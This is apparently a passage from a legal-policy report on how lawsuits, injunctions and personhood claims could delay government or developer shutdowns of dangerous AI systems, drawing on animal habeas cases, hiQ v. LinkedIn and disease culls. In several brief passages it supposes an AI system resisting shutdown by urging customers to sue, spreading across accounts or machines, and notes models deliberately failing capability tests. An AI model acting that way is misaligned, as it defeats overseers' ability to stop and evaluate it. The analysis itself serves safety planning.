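That review offers little protection against abuse. The official who issued the order would also decide whether it was right, and if the Secretary didn't reply in time, the company would lose automatically. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., would provide the independent review. The company would have 60 days to request it, but the judges would have no deadline to rule. The bill also doesn't specify whether the court could suspend an order while reviewing it. Appeals courts normally can, so a court might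 still be able to delay a shutdown under this bill.

The House's official record lists the bill as introduced. Perez wrote in October that Congress had not enacted any federal system for stopping AI. A third proposal may pass before either text. Semafor reported in September that a bill being drafted by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

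### Approval first or review afterward

Under American safety law, the Labor Department needs a court order to stop an imminent danger in a factory, but a federal mine inspector can order everyone out of a dangerous mine on the spot, and the operator can contest the order afterward.

The choice depends on how the cost of late shutdowns compares with the cost of needless ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials want to stop an AI system on 100 occasions. If they need a judge's approval first, the judge rejects every needless request, but one in five necessary stops comes too late, and each late stop costs $1 billion. If they can stop the system first, they prevent every disaster, but each needless stop lasts a week and costs $100 million.

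| Real dangers among 100 requests | Approval first | Stop first, review afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 late stops, $10 billion | 50 needless stops, $5 billion |
| 10 | 2 late stops, $2 billion | 90 needless stops, $9 billion |

Let *q* be the share of requests that concern a real danger, *w* the chance that waiting makes a necessary stop too late, *L* the cost of a late stop and *N* the cost of a needless one. Stopping first is cheaper when

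*qwL* > (1 − *q*)*N*

With the figures above, that is the case when officials are right more than a third of the time. If a late stop cost $100 billion, they would need to be right only about once in 200 requests. But if the danger grew so slowly that waiting made only one in 100 necessary stops too late, and a late stop again cost $1 billion, they would have to be right about 91% of the time.

The calculation uses the same number of requests for both approaches, which favors the second. Officials who don't need a judge would probably order more shutdowns, and they could also threaten a shutdown to get something else from a company. Mowshowitz takes the danger of such threats seriously, even though he wants the government to be able to stop a model without waiting for a judge. If a company gives in to such a threat, the dispute never reaches a court under either approach.

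A law could also let officials stop a system immediately, but have the order expire after perhaps seven days unless a judge extended it. The government would have to prove its case promptly, and a dangerous system would not keep running while officials waited for a judge. Neither text has such a provision. For a shutdown that keeps the weights, this approach seems better than requiring approval first, at least when the danger could grow within hours. Deleting the weights is rarely urgent, so that could still require a judge's approval first.

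### Where the two sides disagree

Anthropic and its critics both believe that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. They differ mainly over how often officials would misuse or misjudge a power to stop it, and there is little evidence on that. The examples of possible overreach are two government actions against one company within four months, and judges disagree about the first.

Perez used two language models to code 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. This suggests that stopping too little is a common problem, but a collection of harmful incidents can't show how often officials would stop a harmless system. When a stop was possible but didn't happen, people dealing with agentic systems, which act on their own, mostly lacked the technical ability to stop them rather than the legal authority, and faster courts would not have helped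 in those cases.

The two sides also disagree about how much of the damage from a needless stop can be repaired. Anthropic restored its models in under three weeks in June, which suggests that such a mistake does little lasting damage. But Mowshowitz believes the episode permanently harmed relations with American allies and the reputation of American technology, and Rozenshtein warned that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole industry. A sudden stop could also be dangerous if a hospital or power company relied on the system. Lieu's bill partly addresses this by having the Secretary consider milder steps when writing the rules, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version.

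Restarting a system can also be slow. Perez surveyed forty laws and other AI governance instruments and found that none fully explained when a stopped system could resume. Lieu's bill doesn't fully explain this either.

The dispute is only about governments forcing a developer to stop. A developer that switches off its own system isn't using state power, and it usually loses money by doing so, which makes abuse less likely. Neither text would require it to ask a judge first. A needless shutdown might still harm its customers, but they could usually seek compensation afterward, which wouldn't require keeping the system running.

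## Who could sue for the system, and how long personhood cases take

The closest precedents for suing on behalf of an AI system to prevent its shutdown are lawsuits on behalf of captive animals. Since 2013, the Nonhuman Rights Project, a nonprofit civil rights firm, has asked American courts to recognize chimpanzees and elephants as legal persons and to order their transfer to sanctuaries. It relies on habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful confinement. It has lost every case that has reached a final ruling.

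### How long the animal cases took

| Animals | Filed | Latest stage | Time | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tommy and Kiko, chimpanzees (New York) | December 2013 | Highest court refused to hear them, May 8, 2018 | About 4 years 5 months | Chimpanzees are not persons and cannot bear legal duties |
| Happy, an elephant (New York) | October 2018 | Lost 5–2 in the highest court, June 14, 2022 | About 3 years 8 months | Habeas corpus protects only human beings |
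| Five elephants at Cheyenne Mountain Zoo (Colorado) | June 2023 | Lost in the highest court, January 21, 2025 | About 1 year 7 months | An elephant is not a "person" under the habeas statute |
| Seven chimpanzees at DeYoung Family Zoo (Michigan) | 2023 | Lost on appeal, October 17, 2025; highest court refused review, July 17, 2026 | More than 2½ years | The common law treats animals as property |
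| Mari and Vaigai, elephants (Hawaii) | October 31, 2023 | Argued in the highest court, November 9, 2026; no ruling reported by early December | More than 3 years so far | Appeals court: "person" in the habeas statute does not include animals |
| Five elephants at Pittsburgh Zoo (Pennsylvania) | October 21, 2025 | Dismissed February 12, 2026; group appealed | Under 4 months to dismissal | Dismissed after the zoo argued that the case should not go ahead |

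Judges can reject these petitions quickly. In Honolulu, the trial judge dismissed the case 77 days after the Nonhuman Rights Project filed it, according to the group's *Mari and Vaigai*. In Michigan, the courts never asked the zoo to respond, according to Duane Morris' *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another "Personhood" Case*. Appeals take up most of the time. After three years, the Honolulu lawyers are still arguing over whether the elephants may have a hearing. The elephants' attorney asked the justices in November to declare them eligible for one, Angarone (2026) reports in *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*.

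Some of the judges' reasons would apply to software and others might not. An appeals court rejected Tommy's petition because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer for their actions. Fahey, who sat on New York's highest court when it turned the chimpanzees away, disagrees with that test in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026). He now argues that a right to liberty should depend on a being's autonomy. Justice Elizabeth Welch, dissenting in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), objects that a test based on duties would also exclude people too young or too ill to make decisions.

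An AI system might do better than a chimpanzee on the duties test, since it can follow written rules and make promises. But it would fail the test that New York applied to Happy. *Habeas Relief Not Applicable to Non-Human Animals* (Russell and Mann, 2022) summarizes the majority's view that habeas corpus protects only the liberty of human beings. The Michigan appeals court's reasoning fits software at least as well as chimpanzees, because a developer plainly owns its model's weights. That court also refused to make an exception for intelligent animals because such an exception would have "no natural stopping point" (CBS News, *Chimpanzees don't have human rights, must stay in Michigan zoo, court rules*). Judges would probably worry about this even more with a system that its owner can copy at will.

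The animals' lawyers also had better evidence than an AI system's lawyers would have. Welch called the scientific evidence of chimpanzees' autonomy "seemingly undisputed". Experts disagree about whether any AI system has interests.

The Colorado court also objected that the group wanted to move the elephants from one form of confinement to another, while habeas corpus exists to release people. The Hawaii Intermediate Court of Appeals' *Summary Disposition Order* (2026) adopts this reasoning. The objection is even stronger for an AI system, because its lawyers would not be asking for its release.

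### The order that kept Happy in New York

The table does not predict how long a court could delay a shutdown, because while a case is pending, the party that can get what it wants without the court's help has the advantage. A zoo wants to keep its animal, so a slow case does it little harm. Happy had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977 and died there in May 2026, almost four years after losing her case. A developer that wants to switch off its system can do so on the day somebody sues unless an interim order forbids it, so a slow case helps the plaintiff only while such an order is in force.

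Happy's lawyers did win an interim order. In September 2019, the zoo refused to promise that it would keep her in New York until the next hearing, although it had said it did not intend to move her. According to the Nonhuman Rights Project (2019), moving her to another state would have ended the New York courts' power over the case. Justice Alison Tuitt granted a temporary restraining order on September 30, about a day after the group asked. On October 21 she told the zoo to leave things as they were until she ruled on a preliminary injunction.

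Tuitt already had doubts about the underlying case. Courthouse News' *Elephant to Stay in Bronx Zoo During Fight Over Her Rights* reports that at the October hearing the group's president, Steven Wise, compared Happy to James Somerset, an enslaved man whom an English court freed in 1772. "But that was a human being," Tuitt replied. On February 19, 2020, she ruled that precedent prevented her from treating Happy as a person.

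If the restraint lasted until that ruling, the judge kept the situation unchanged for 142 days on behalf of a plaintiff that, in her view, the law did not recognize. In the first section's hacking example, that delay would be far too long if the danger doubled every three days. If it doubled every month, it would have reached about 2,700 accounts, still within the limit of 10,000.

This is the best evidence in the animal cases that a weak personhood claim could cause a meaningful delay, but the comparison is limited because the order did the zoo almost no harm. By the group's account, Tuitt asked the zoo's lawyers what harm the order would do, and they had no good answer. A developer that feared a catastrophe could cite that risk.

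The argument for the order is also much stronger against deletion than against a shutdown. If the zoo had moved Happy away, the court might have had nothing left to decide. The Nonhuman Rights Project had made the same argument for Tommy in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Deleting a model's weights could end a case for the same reason, but a shutdown that kept the weights would not, because the court could still order a restart.

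The Pittsburgh case shows that filing a lawsuit may not stop a defendant from acting before a judge grants an order. The group learned that the zoo planned to send two of the elephants, Victoria and Zuri, to its breeding center. On October 21, 2025, it filed its habeas petition and a request to block the transfer. The court scheduled a hearing for November 10. The zoo moved the elephants on October 27, and the group found out only at the hearing, according to Davis (2025), in *We've filed a second lawsuit against the Pittsburgh Zoo*. Its lawyers then asked the judge to reverse the move. He refused without giving a reason, according to Choplin (2025), in *Court case update and how you can help*. A developer that shut a system down six days after being sued, with no order in force, would be in the same position as the zoo.

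In January 2026, another judge in Pittsburgh issued a habeas order requiring the zoo to justify the elephants' confinement at a hearing in March. The hearing would go ahead only if she first rejected the zoo's motion to dismiss (Holt, 2026, *Judge Issues Pennsylvania's First Habeas Corpus Order for Nonhuman Animals*). She dismissed the case in February.

An interim order usually lapses once a trial judge rules against the plaintiff, unless a court extends it for the appeal. The Nonhuman Rights Project's detailed timeline of Happy's case, *Happy*, lists no further order keeping her in New York during nearly 28 months of appeals. An AI system that lost at trial could therefore be shut down long before its case ended.

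A developer can also delay a shutdown without a court order, by promising to change nothing until a hearing. Lawyers often agree to this because it seems harmless and avoids an argument over a restraining order. In an emergency, a developer should refuse, even though refusing may prompt the plaintiff to ask for an order, as it did in Happy's case.

### Who could file for an AI system

An outside organization filed all of these petitions. State habeas rules broadly allow this because prisoners often can't reach a court themselves. Duane Morris notes that Michigan lets any person bring a habeas action on a prisoner's behalf. New York also lets someone else file. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley* (2015), Justice Barbara Jaffe of the New York Supreme Court accepted that the group could file for Hercules and Leo, two chimpanzees at a state university, but she denied the petition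 because precedent did not treat chimpanzees as persons.

A human or an organization could probably file a state habeas petition for an AI system without proving any close connection to it. The dispute would be over whether the system was a person whom anyone could represent. Such a petition is also more likely to be filed in state court, since federal habeas corpus mostly concerns people held by a government.

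Federal courts are stricter about who may speak for somebody else. In *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), the Supreme Court required a "next friend", who sues on behalf of a party who cannot, to explain why that party can't appear and to be truly dedicated to the party's interests. It also suggested that the next friend must have a significant relationship with the party. A former employee who had worked closely with a model, or a longtime user, might claim such a relationship. Two volunteers could make opposite claims about what the system wanted, and the system might give each a different answer when asked.

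The best-known federal test case is *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), in which the animal rights group PETA sued a photographer for infringing a monkey's copyright in pictures it had taken with his camera. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Washington State, held that PETA couldn't act as the monkey's next friend. It reluctantly accepted that the Constitution allowed the monkey to sue, because of an earlier decision about whales and dolphins. The monkey lost because the Copyright Act did not authorize animals to bring claims. Many leading AI developers are based in those two states, so an AI system's lawyers might argue there that the Constitution doesn't bar it from suing, but they would still need a statute or a right that covered software.

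Current AI agents could draft a complaint on their own behalf, but a federal complaint needs the signature of a lawyer or of the party bringing it. A lawyer may sign if there is a serious argument for changing the law, so the system might find one willing to do so. It would have difficulty hiring that lawyer, however, because a contract needs two parties that the law recognizes. Supporters could form a corporation to get around this, as BINA48's lawyers said they had done. The corporation could sue, but it would need an injury of its own, which owning or renting a copy of the system might supply.

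An organization suing in its own name has the same problem. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a longstanding interest in a subject does not give an organization standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), it held that an organization can't create standing by spending money to oppose something. An association of people who use the system has a better chance, because it can sue on behalf of members who would have standing themselves.

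The developer's lawyers would raise these objections on the first day, arguing that the system is property, that nobody has authority to speak for it, and that its supporters have lost nothing. A judge could agree and dismiss the suit at once, as a Michigan court did without hearing from the zoo. In federal court, a plaintiff who seeks a preliminary injunction must also clearly show that standing is likely, under *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024).

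But an objection to standing does not automatically prevent a court from briefly delaying a shutdown. In *United States v. Shipp* (1906), the Supreme Court held that it could order people to keep things as they were while it decided whether it had jurisdiction, and could punish them for disobeying. The case arose after a mob lynched Ed Johnson, a prisoner in Tennessee whose execution the Court had put on hold. A judge faced with an unfamiliar claim on behalf of an AI system could use the same power to delay its shutdown for a few days. Tuitt, a state judge, did something similar when she kept Happy the elephant in New York before deciding whether Happy could have rights.

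### State laws against AI personhood

Two of the Hawaii appeals judges suggested that the elephants' supporters ask the legislature to change the law. Some legislatures have already denied personhood to animals, in the same laws that deny it to AI systems. Idaho enacted such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho's statute denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excludes a similar list from its definition of a person, and Utah forbids government bodies to grant or recognize personhood for anything on its list.

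Liebman (2026), who collected the legislative histories of these statutes, calls them the first of their kind. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on the bills, traces the early ones to a reaction against the "rights of nature" movement, which wants the law to treat rivers and other natural objects as persons. AI was not the statutes' main target, but the bills have focused more on it since 2025. Many share almost identical wording, and hardly anyone has organized against them.

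AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills to ban AI personhood in 12 states since 2022. A Wisconsin bill would have declared that AI systems are not conscious and denied them all legal rights, including the right to marry. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

Where one of these laws is in force, it largely rules out a state-law suit in the system's own name. It also blocks the Nonhuman Rights Project's usual strategy of asking judges to update the common law, because a statute overrides the common law. This would save time in an emergency, because the developer's lawyer could cite one sentence in the state code and the judge wouldn't have to consider whether the system is conscious.

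The laws are limited in several ways. None of those three states is home to a leading AI developer, and a plaintiff would try to sue elsewhere. A state can't decide who counts as a person under the US Constitution or a federal statute. A law that denies personhood to AI does not necessarily deny it to a company that an AI system runs. And a legislature can repeal its law, although The Regulatory Review describes the question as permanently closed.

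Congress might also remove state bans on AI personhood by accident, if it broadly overrode state AI laws. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that the Trump administration has been trying to stop states from regulating AI.

### Plaintiffs who need no theory of personhood

None of these laws affects people or ordinary companies with something to lose, so such plaintiffs are more likely to delay a shutdown than anyone who claims to represent the system. A system that resisted shutdown could urge its customers to sue, and a supporter could become a customer in order to sue. The judge would still ask how much that customer stood to lose.

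Business customers have the most obvious claim, breach of contract. Suppose a hospital has built its record-keeping around a model, and its contract guarantees six months' notice before the developer withdraws the model. The hospital could ask the court to enforce the notice period. If the contract had no such clause but the developer had published a retirement date, the hospital might argue that it had reasonably relied on that promise.

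The usual obstacle to a customer's suit is that a court will not order a company to keep performing a contract if money would make up for the loss. Standard terms also tend to let a developer suspend its service for security reasons and limit what it owes if it does, though a large customer may have negotiated those terms away. The most serious case would come from a customer that could show that patients would be hurt, or that its business would collapse before it could switch to another model. The judge would then have to weigh that visible, immediate harm against the predicted harm of leaving the system running.

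Users could sue under consumer protection law if the developer had sold them a subscription by making a promise that it then broke. Most would have lost only a small fee, which the company could refund, and many consumer contracts require arbitration instead of a lawsuit. A refund wouldn't make up for the loss of a model that someone had become attached to, but courts rarely treat that kind of loss as a reason to keep a commercial service going. Users may have more influence outside court. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users' complaints persuaded the company to restore it for paying customers within days.

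Investors could claim that the directors had breached their duties to the company by switching off its main source of income. They would normally have to bring the claim on the company's behalf, after asking the board to act or showing why asking would be pointless. Courts also defer to directors who made an informed decision in good faith, and stopping a dangerous product is a fairly easy decision to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits, so an investor would find it even harder to argue that the board should not have considered safety. An investor with a contractual veto over major decisions would have a much better claim. The veto could cover permanently retiring a flagship model and, if carelessly drafted, might also cover an emergency shutdown.

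A lender to the developer could ask a court to forbid deletion of the system's weights if they were security for the loan, because deletion would destroy that security. The loan agreement may also forbid the developer to dispose of valuable assets. The lender would have less reason to object to a shutdown that kept the weights, unless the agreement required the developer to keep its business running.

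Bankruptcy is a harder case because it can block a shutdown before any judge has considered the danger. When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, federal law automatically bars outsiders from taking control of its property. A cloud provider might therefore need the bankruptcy court's permission to cut off a bankrupt customer's dangerous system. The bankrupt company itself could usually keep making routine decisions, but switching off its main product might not count as routine. Government agencies using their safety powers are largely exempt from the bar, so an official order would be faster than asking the court for permission.

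People already suing the developer, such as someone the system had harmed, may want it to preserve the model so that experts can examine it. Companies must preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, and a court can order them to, as one did with OpenAI's chat logs in 2025. The need for evidence is a strong argument against deleting the model but a weak one against shutting it down, because a shutdown keeps the weights. The plaintiff might also ask the developer to save each running copy's working memory before stopping it, since that could contain the only record of what the copy was doing. A delay of a few minutes to save it would rarely matter, but if the system could use that time to spread to other machines, the developer would have to stop it immediately and explain the missing evidence to the judge later.

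## How quickly a court can freeze a decision, and for how long

A plaintiff with a good claim still needs to get a court order before the developer switches the system off. American judges can rule on an emergency request within days, and sometimes within hours. If they grant it, the order may block the shutdown for months or years while the case moves through the courts.

### Emergency requests

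On March 4, 2026, Seth Brunell made a request much like BINA48's to a real court in Vermont. He asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from altering its model. He believed he had found four entities in the software and that the planned changes would harm or destroy them. Judge Daniel Richardson refused the request at 6:09 that evening.

Richardson's ruling in *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (Vermont Superior Court, 2026) rests mainly on standing. Brunell, who is not a lawyer, could not bring claims for someone else, and he had no legal relationship with the entities. He also had to assume that they were autonomous and had free will and rights that overrode OpenAI's right to control its own software. His own loss seemed to be disrupted income, which money could compensate. The judge did not dismiss the case and offered a hearing on a preliminary injunction once Brunell had formally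 notified OpenAI.

The court denied this request in a day, before OpenAI had to respond, because of the objections to suing on a system's behalf. A business that faced collapse without the model and hired a lawyer would avoid both of Brunell's problems.

A stronger emergency request can succeed almost as fast. On April 9, 2026, a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fueled his delusions. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. On April 10, she asked the court to keep him off all of OpenAI's products and to make the company check that he had not opened new accounts (Jane Doe, *Ex Parte Application for TRO*, 2026). Three days later, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until May 6, when he would consider a longer injunction (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker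 to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

The order was easy to grant because OpenAI had already locked the account and so lost almost nothing, while Doe described a danger to her life. Kahn was also keeping something switched off, whereas a plaintiff fighting a shutdown would want the system running. Judges have also used restraining orders against dangerous software. Perez cites orders from 2010 and 2011 that helped take down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. A developer that described a specific danger as clearly as Doe did could expect a judge to take it just as seriously.

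Most of the delay in Doe's case happened before she went to court. Her complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. If so, the judge's order came about eight months after the first warning and four days after Doe sued.

Kahn's order was to last 23 days. In the first section's hacking example, if the danger doubled every three days, an order forbidding a shutdown for that long would leave the system in control of about 20,000 accounts, twice the number the developer could repair. Federal rules are somewhat stricter. A restraining order that a federal judge grants without notice to the other side expires after at most 14 days, unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. After 14 days, the system would control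 about 2,500 accounts, which the developer could still repair. After one extension of the same length, it would control about 65,000.

### Plaintiffs who wait too long

On May 7, 2026, Minnesota banned AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people, effective August 1. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on July 27 and asked for a restraining order on July 29. Judge Donovan Frank (2026) refused two days later in *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison*, reasoning that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited until three days before the ban was to take effect.

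Frank had first asked the two sides to agree to leave things as they were while he considered the case. They could not agree, so he set a fast schedule, with a hearing on August 19. On September 4 he also refused a preliminary injunction. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his view that the late filing "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". He also thought the public interest weighed heavily in the state's favor, because xAI did not dispute that nudified images did harm.

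xAI appealed, and had told the court it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Frank would not block the law during the appeal either, according to Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (2026).

The federal appeals court above Frank takes the same view of delay. In February 2026 it ruled against a Minnesota legislator who had waited 16 months to seek an injunction against the state's ban on election deepfakes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), the court thought the wait undercut the "sense of urgency" that normally accompanies such a request.

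These rulings help a developer that retires a model on a published date, because a customer that heard about the retirement in January and sued on the last day of May would have to explain the delay. They help much less in an emergency. If the developer decides at noon to switch a system off at three, a customer that reaches a judge by two has acted as promptly as anyone could.

The Minnesota case also shows how much depends on the first ruling. The court decided on the preliminary injunction 37 days after xAI's motion, and the ban was in force for nearly all of that time because Frank had refused the restraining order. If he had granted it and kept extending it, the state would have had to wait to enforce the ban. He made that first decision in two days, before the state had filed its full response. A judge ruling on a developer's emergency request to block a shutdown would have even less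 information, and could not cite a nearly unanimous vote as evidence that the danger was real.

### Five years of forced access

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, hiQ, a small company, persuaded a court to stop the much larger LinkedIn from cutting off its access. The order lasted almost five years, although hiQ eventually lost.

hiQ Labs, founded in 2012, used automated programs to copy public profiles from the professional networking site LinkedIn. It sold employers two products. Keeper predicted which employees a rival was likely to recruit, and Skill Mapper summarized the skills of a workforce. hiQ had no agreement that entitled it to the data, but both products depended on it, much as many startups now depend on a single AI model.

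LinkedIn had known about hiQ since at least October 2015, when its employees began attending hiQ's conferences. On May 23, 2017, LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter demanding that it stop accessing LinkedIn's site, and put up technical barriers to block hiQ. hiQ sued two weeks later and asked for a restraining order. After a hearing, the two companies agreed to a standstill that preserved hiQ's access until the judge could consider a preliminary injunction.

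In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, Judge Edward Chen granted the injunction on August 14, 2017. He ordered LinkedIn to withdraw its letter, remove the barriers and put up no new ones. He found that hiQ faced irreparable harm, based on its chief executive's statement to the court that the company would have to lay off most of its staff and close.

LinkedIn argued that hiQ threatened its members' privacy because some members, for example, might not want an employer to learn that they were updating their profiles. Chen thought this argument had some merit but found little evidence for it. LinkedIn had tolerated hiQ for five years and could not show any harm. It had more than 500 million users but produced only three complaints about outside companies collecting data, none of which mentioned hiQ.

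Because hiQ had so much more to lose, Chen did not require it to show that it would probably win. Courts in the Ninth Circuit use a sliding scale. If the balance of hardship tips sharply toward the plaintiff, the plaintiff only has to raise "serious questions" about the law. hiQ raised such questions, partly because LinkedIn was about to launch a product much like Skill Mapper and might have been trying to get rid of a competitor.

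The appeals took almost five years. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in September 2019. In 2021, the Supreme Court set that decision aside and told the appeals court to reconsider it in light of a new ruling on the federal computer crime law. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction again in April 2022. Berzon (2022) wrote that opinion, *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, from a 2018 record and acknowledged that some of the facts had probably become obsolete.

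By then, hiQ had hardly any business to protect. Its customers had left despite the injunction, and it had started winding down in 2018. LinkedIn asked Chen in 2021 to lift the order because hiQ was out of business, but he waited for the appeals court. He lifted it on August 1, 2022, two weeks short of five years after granting it. *Court Dissolves hiQ's Injunction Against LinkedIn*, on Eric Goldman's blog, asks why the injunction lasted four years after hiQ had left the industry.

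Chen ruled later that year that LinkedIn's user agreement validly prohibited the copying. In December, hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. Neuburger (2022) notes in *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* that a settlement sets no precedent, so lawyers will mostly remember and cite the Ninth Circuit opinion in hiQ's favor.

A company whose only product runs on a developer's model could make hiQ's argument in the same courts. It could also accuse the developer of wanting to eliminate a competitor, since AI developers often sell products that compete with their customers'. The developer would need to show a kind of danger that was absent from LinkedIn's case. That would be hard if it had known about the problem for months and kept selling the model, because a judge might ask, as Chen did, why it had suddenly changed its mind.

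Chen's injunction still let LinkedIn use technical measures against intrusions and attacks, and Berzon wrote that an order preventing a company from securing its website against malicious actors "would raise serious concerns". A judge could write a similar exception into an order about an AI system, requiring the developer to keep the system available only as long as it did nothing dangerous. That would make the order much safer if the developer could decide for itself when the exception applied. Judge Dutton's exception in BINA48's second hearing would instead have required the owner to come back to court before using it.

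### Orders to preserve evidence

The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. By January 2025, the court was hearing complaints that OpenAI was deleting records of ChatGPT's answers, which the newspaper's lawyers wanted to search for copied text. On May 13, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete and to store them separately.

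OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' privacy, since some had deleted their conversations on purpose. A few days later, Wang refused to reconsider, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025). Judge Sidney Stein also refused in June. He thought it fair to infer that some users would delete their conversations because they had been infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

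OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on September 26, after 136 days, because the two sides agreed to end it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required the company to keep the logs it had already saved.

A court can therefore force a leading AI developer to keep data for months, over its objections. But OpenAI could comply by moving data into storage, and a developer could likewise store a model's weights and still shut the system down. If experts needed to study how the model behaved, they could later run a copy under controlled conditions.

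Ignoring that duty can be expensive. In the hiQ case, Chen decided that LinkedIn should receive money because hiQ had failed to preserve evidence, and that the jury could take the missing evidence into account. Soon afterward, hiQ had to destroy what it still had. LinkedIn and hiQ Labs' *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022) lists source code, dozens of databases, cloud backups and copies on individual computers. A developer could similarly be banned from deleting a dangerous model and then ordered to delete every copy.

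### Lawsuits against safety measures

Courts have also delayed officials who, unlike LinkedIn and OpenAI, were trying to prevent a disaster. Two of the longest delays involved animals with infectious diseases.

In December 2024, some of the about 400 ostriches at Universal Ostrich Farms in British Columbia began to die. Tests found H5N1 avian influenza on December 31. Less than an hour later, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency ordered the farm to have the whole flock killed by February 1, 2025. The agency did not carry out the cull until November, more than nine months after the deadline.

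Three courts caused most of the delay. The Federal Court suspended the cull on January 31, the day before the deadline. It ruled for the agency in May, but in June the Federal Court of Appeal suspended the cull again while it considered the farm's appeal, which it rejected in August. The Supreme Court of Canada ordered another pause in September. On November 6 it declined to hear the case, and marksmen began shooting the roughly 300 remaining birds that evening.

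The courts took the virus seriously. Justice Russel Zinn, who decided the case in May, accepted that the agency could reasonably kill an entire infected flock to protect people, other animals and Canada's poultry exports. But the ostriches were under quarantine on one farm, and killing them would have made the farm's legal challenge pointless.

Nobody has publicly traced a human infection or an outbreak on another farm to the ostriches. That may have been partly luck, because the agency had fined the owners for breaching the quarantine and for failing to report the first deaths. In the hacking example, nine months would be too long even for the slowest danger, which doubles every 30 days, because the system would control about 60,000 accounts by the end.

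The English case lasted longer and involved a single alpaca. Helen Macdonald, a veterinary nurse in Gloucestershire, imported Geronimo from New Zealand in 2017. He tested positive for bovine tuberculosis twice that year, and the government decided to have him killed. Macdonald argued that injections he received before the tests had caused false positives. The High Court rejected her challenge in 2019 and refused a last-minute injunction in August 2021. Officials killed Geronimo on August 31, almost four years after his first positive test.

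The judges accepted that bovine tuberculosis was a serious threat to cattle and deferred to the government's experts on the tests. For most of those years, the government seems to have waited because litigation was pending, not because a court had forbidden it to act. A developer might also wait if its lawyers advised against switching off a system during a lawsuit. Nobody has publicly traced another infection to Geronimo. Vets found suspicious lesions in his body, but the laboratory could not grow the bacterium from his tissue, so the dispute over the tests was never resolved.

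Both owners asked for another test, and both governments refused. The operator of a business built on an AI system could likewise ask a court for one more evaluation before the shutdown, on the grounds that the system had behaved perfectly for a month. A judge might be tempted to grant such a modest-sounding request, but each evaluation would take time. Some models have also deliberately failed tests of their abilities, so passing another evaluation would be much weaker evidence about such a system than a blood test is about an ostrich.

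### The drilling moratorium

The Department of the Interior imposed its six-month drilling moratorium in May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers and started an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships carried supplies to the rigs, sued along with other companies, and on June 22 Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium.

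Feldman accepted that a blowout was a catastrophe. As Perez describes it, he objected that the department had imposed a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. An AI company could raise the same objection if the government stopped every frontier model because one had misbehaved. The objection would be a weak argument for keeping other copies of the misbehaving model running, because they have the same weights and probably the same fault.

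The injunction delayed the department very little. On July 12, twenty days after the ruling, it replaced the moratorium with one that did much the same thing. Drilling companies had not gone back to work in between. The Fifth Circuit, the region's appeals court, refused the department's request to suspend the injunction, partly because the department had not shown that drilling was likely to resume. The second moratorium ended in October. No second blowout followed, but because the rigs were idle, that is little evidence that blocking the moratorium was safe.

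Feldman held the department in contempt for reissuing the moratorium and ordered it to pay more than $500,000 in legal fees. The Fifth Circuit reversed him because the injunction had prohibited only the first moratorium. Perez adds that the pause did lasting economic damage. Rigs left the Gulf, new permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A judge weighing the harm of a long AI shutdown might consider effects like these, even if the developer could restart the system in an afternoon.

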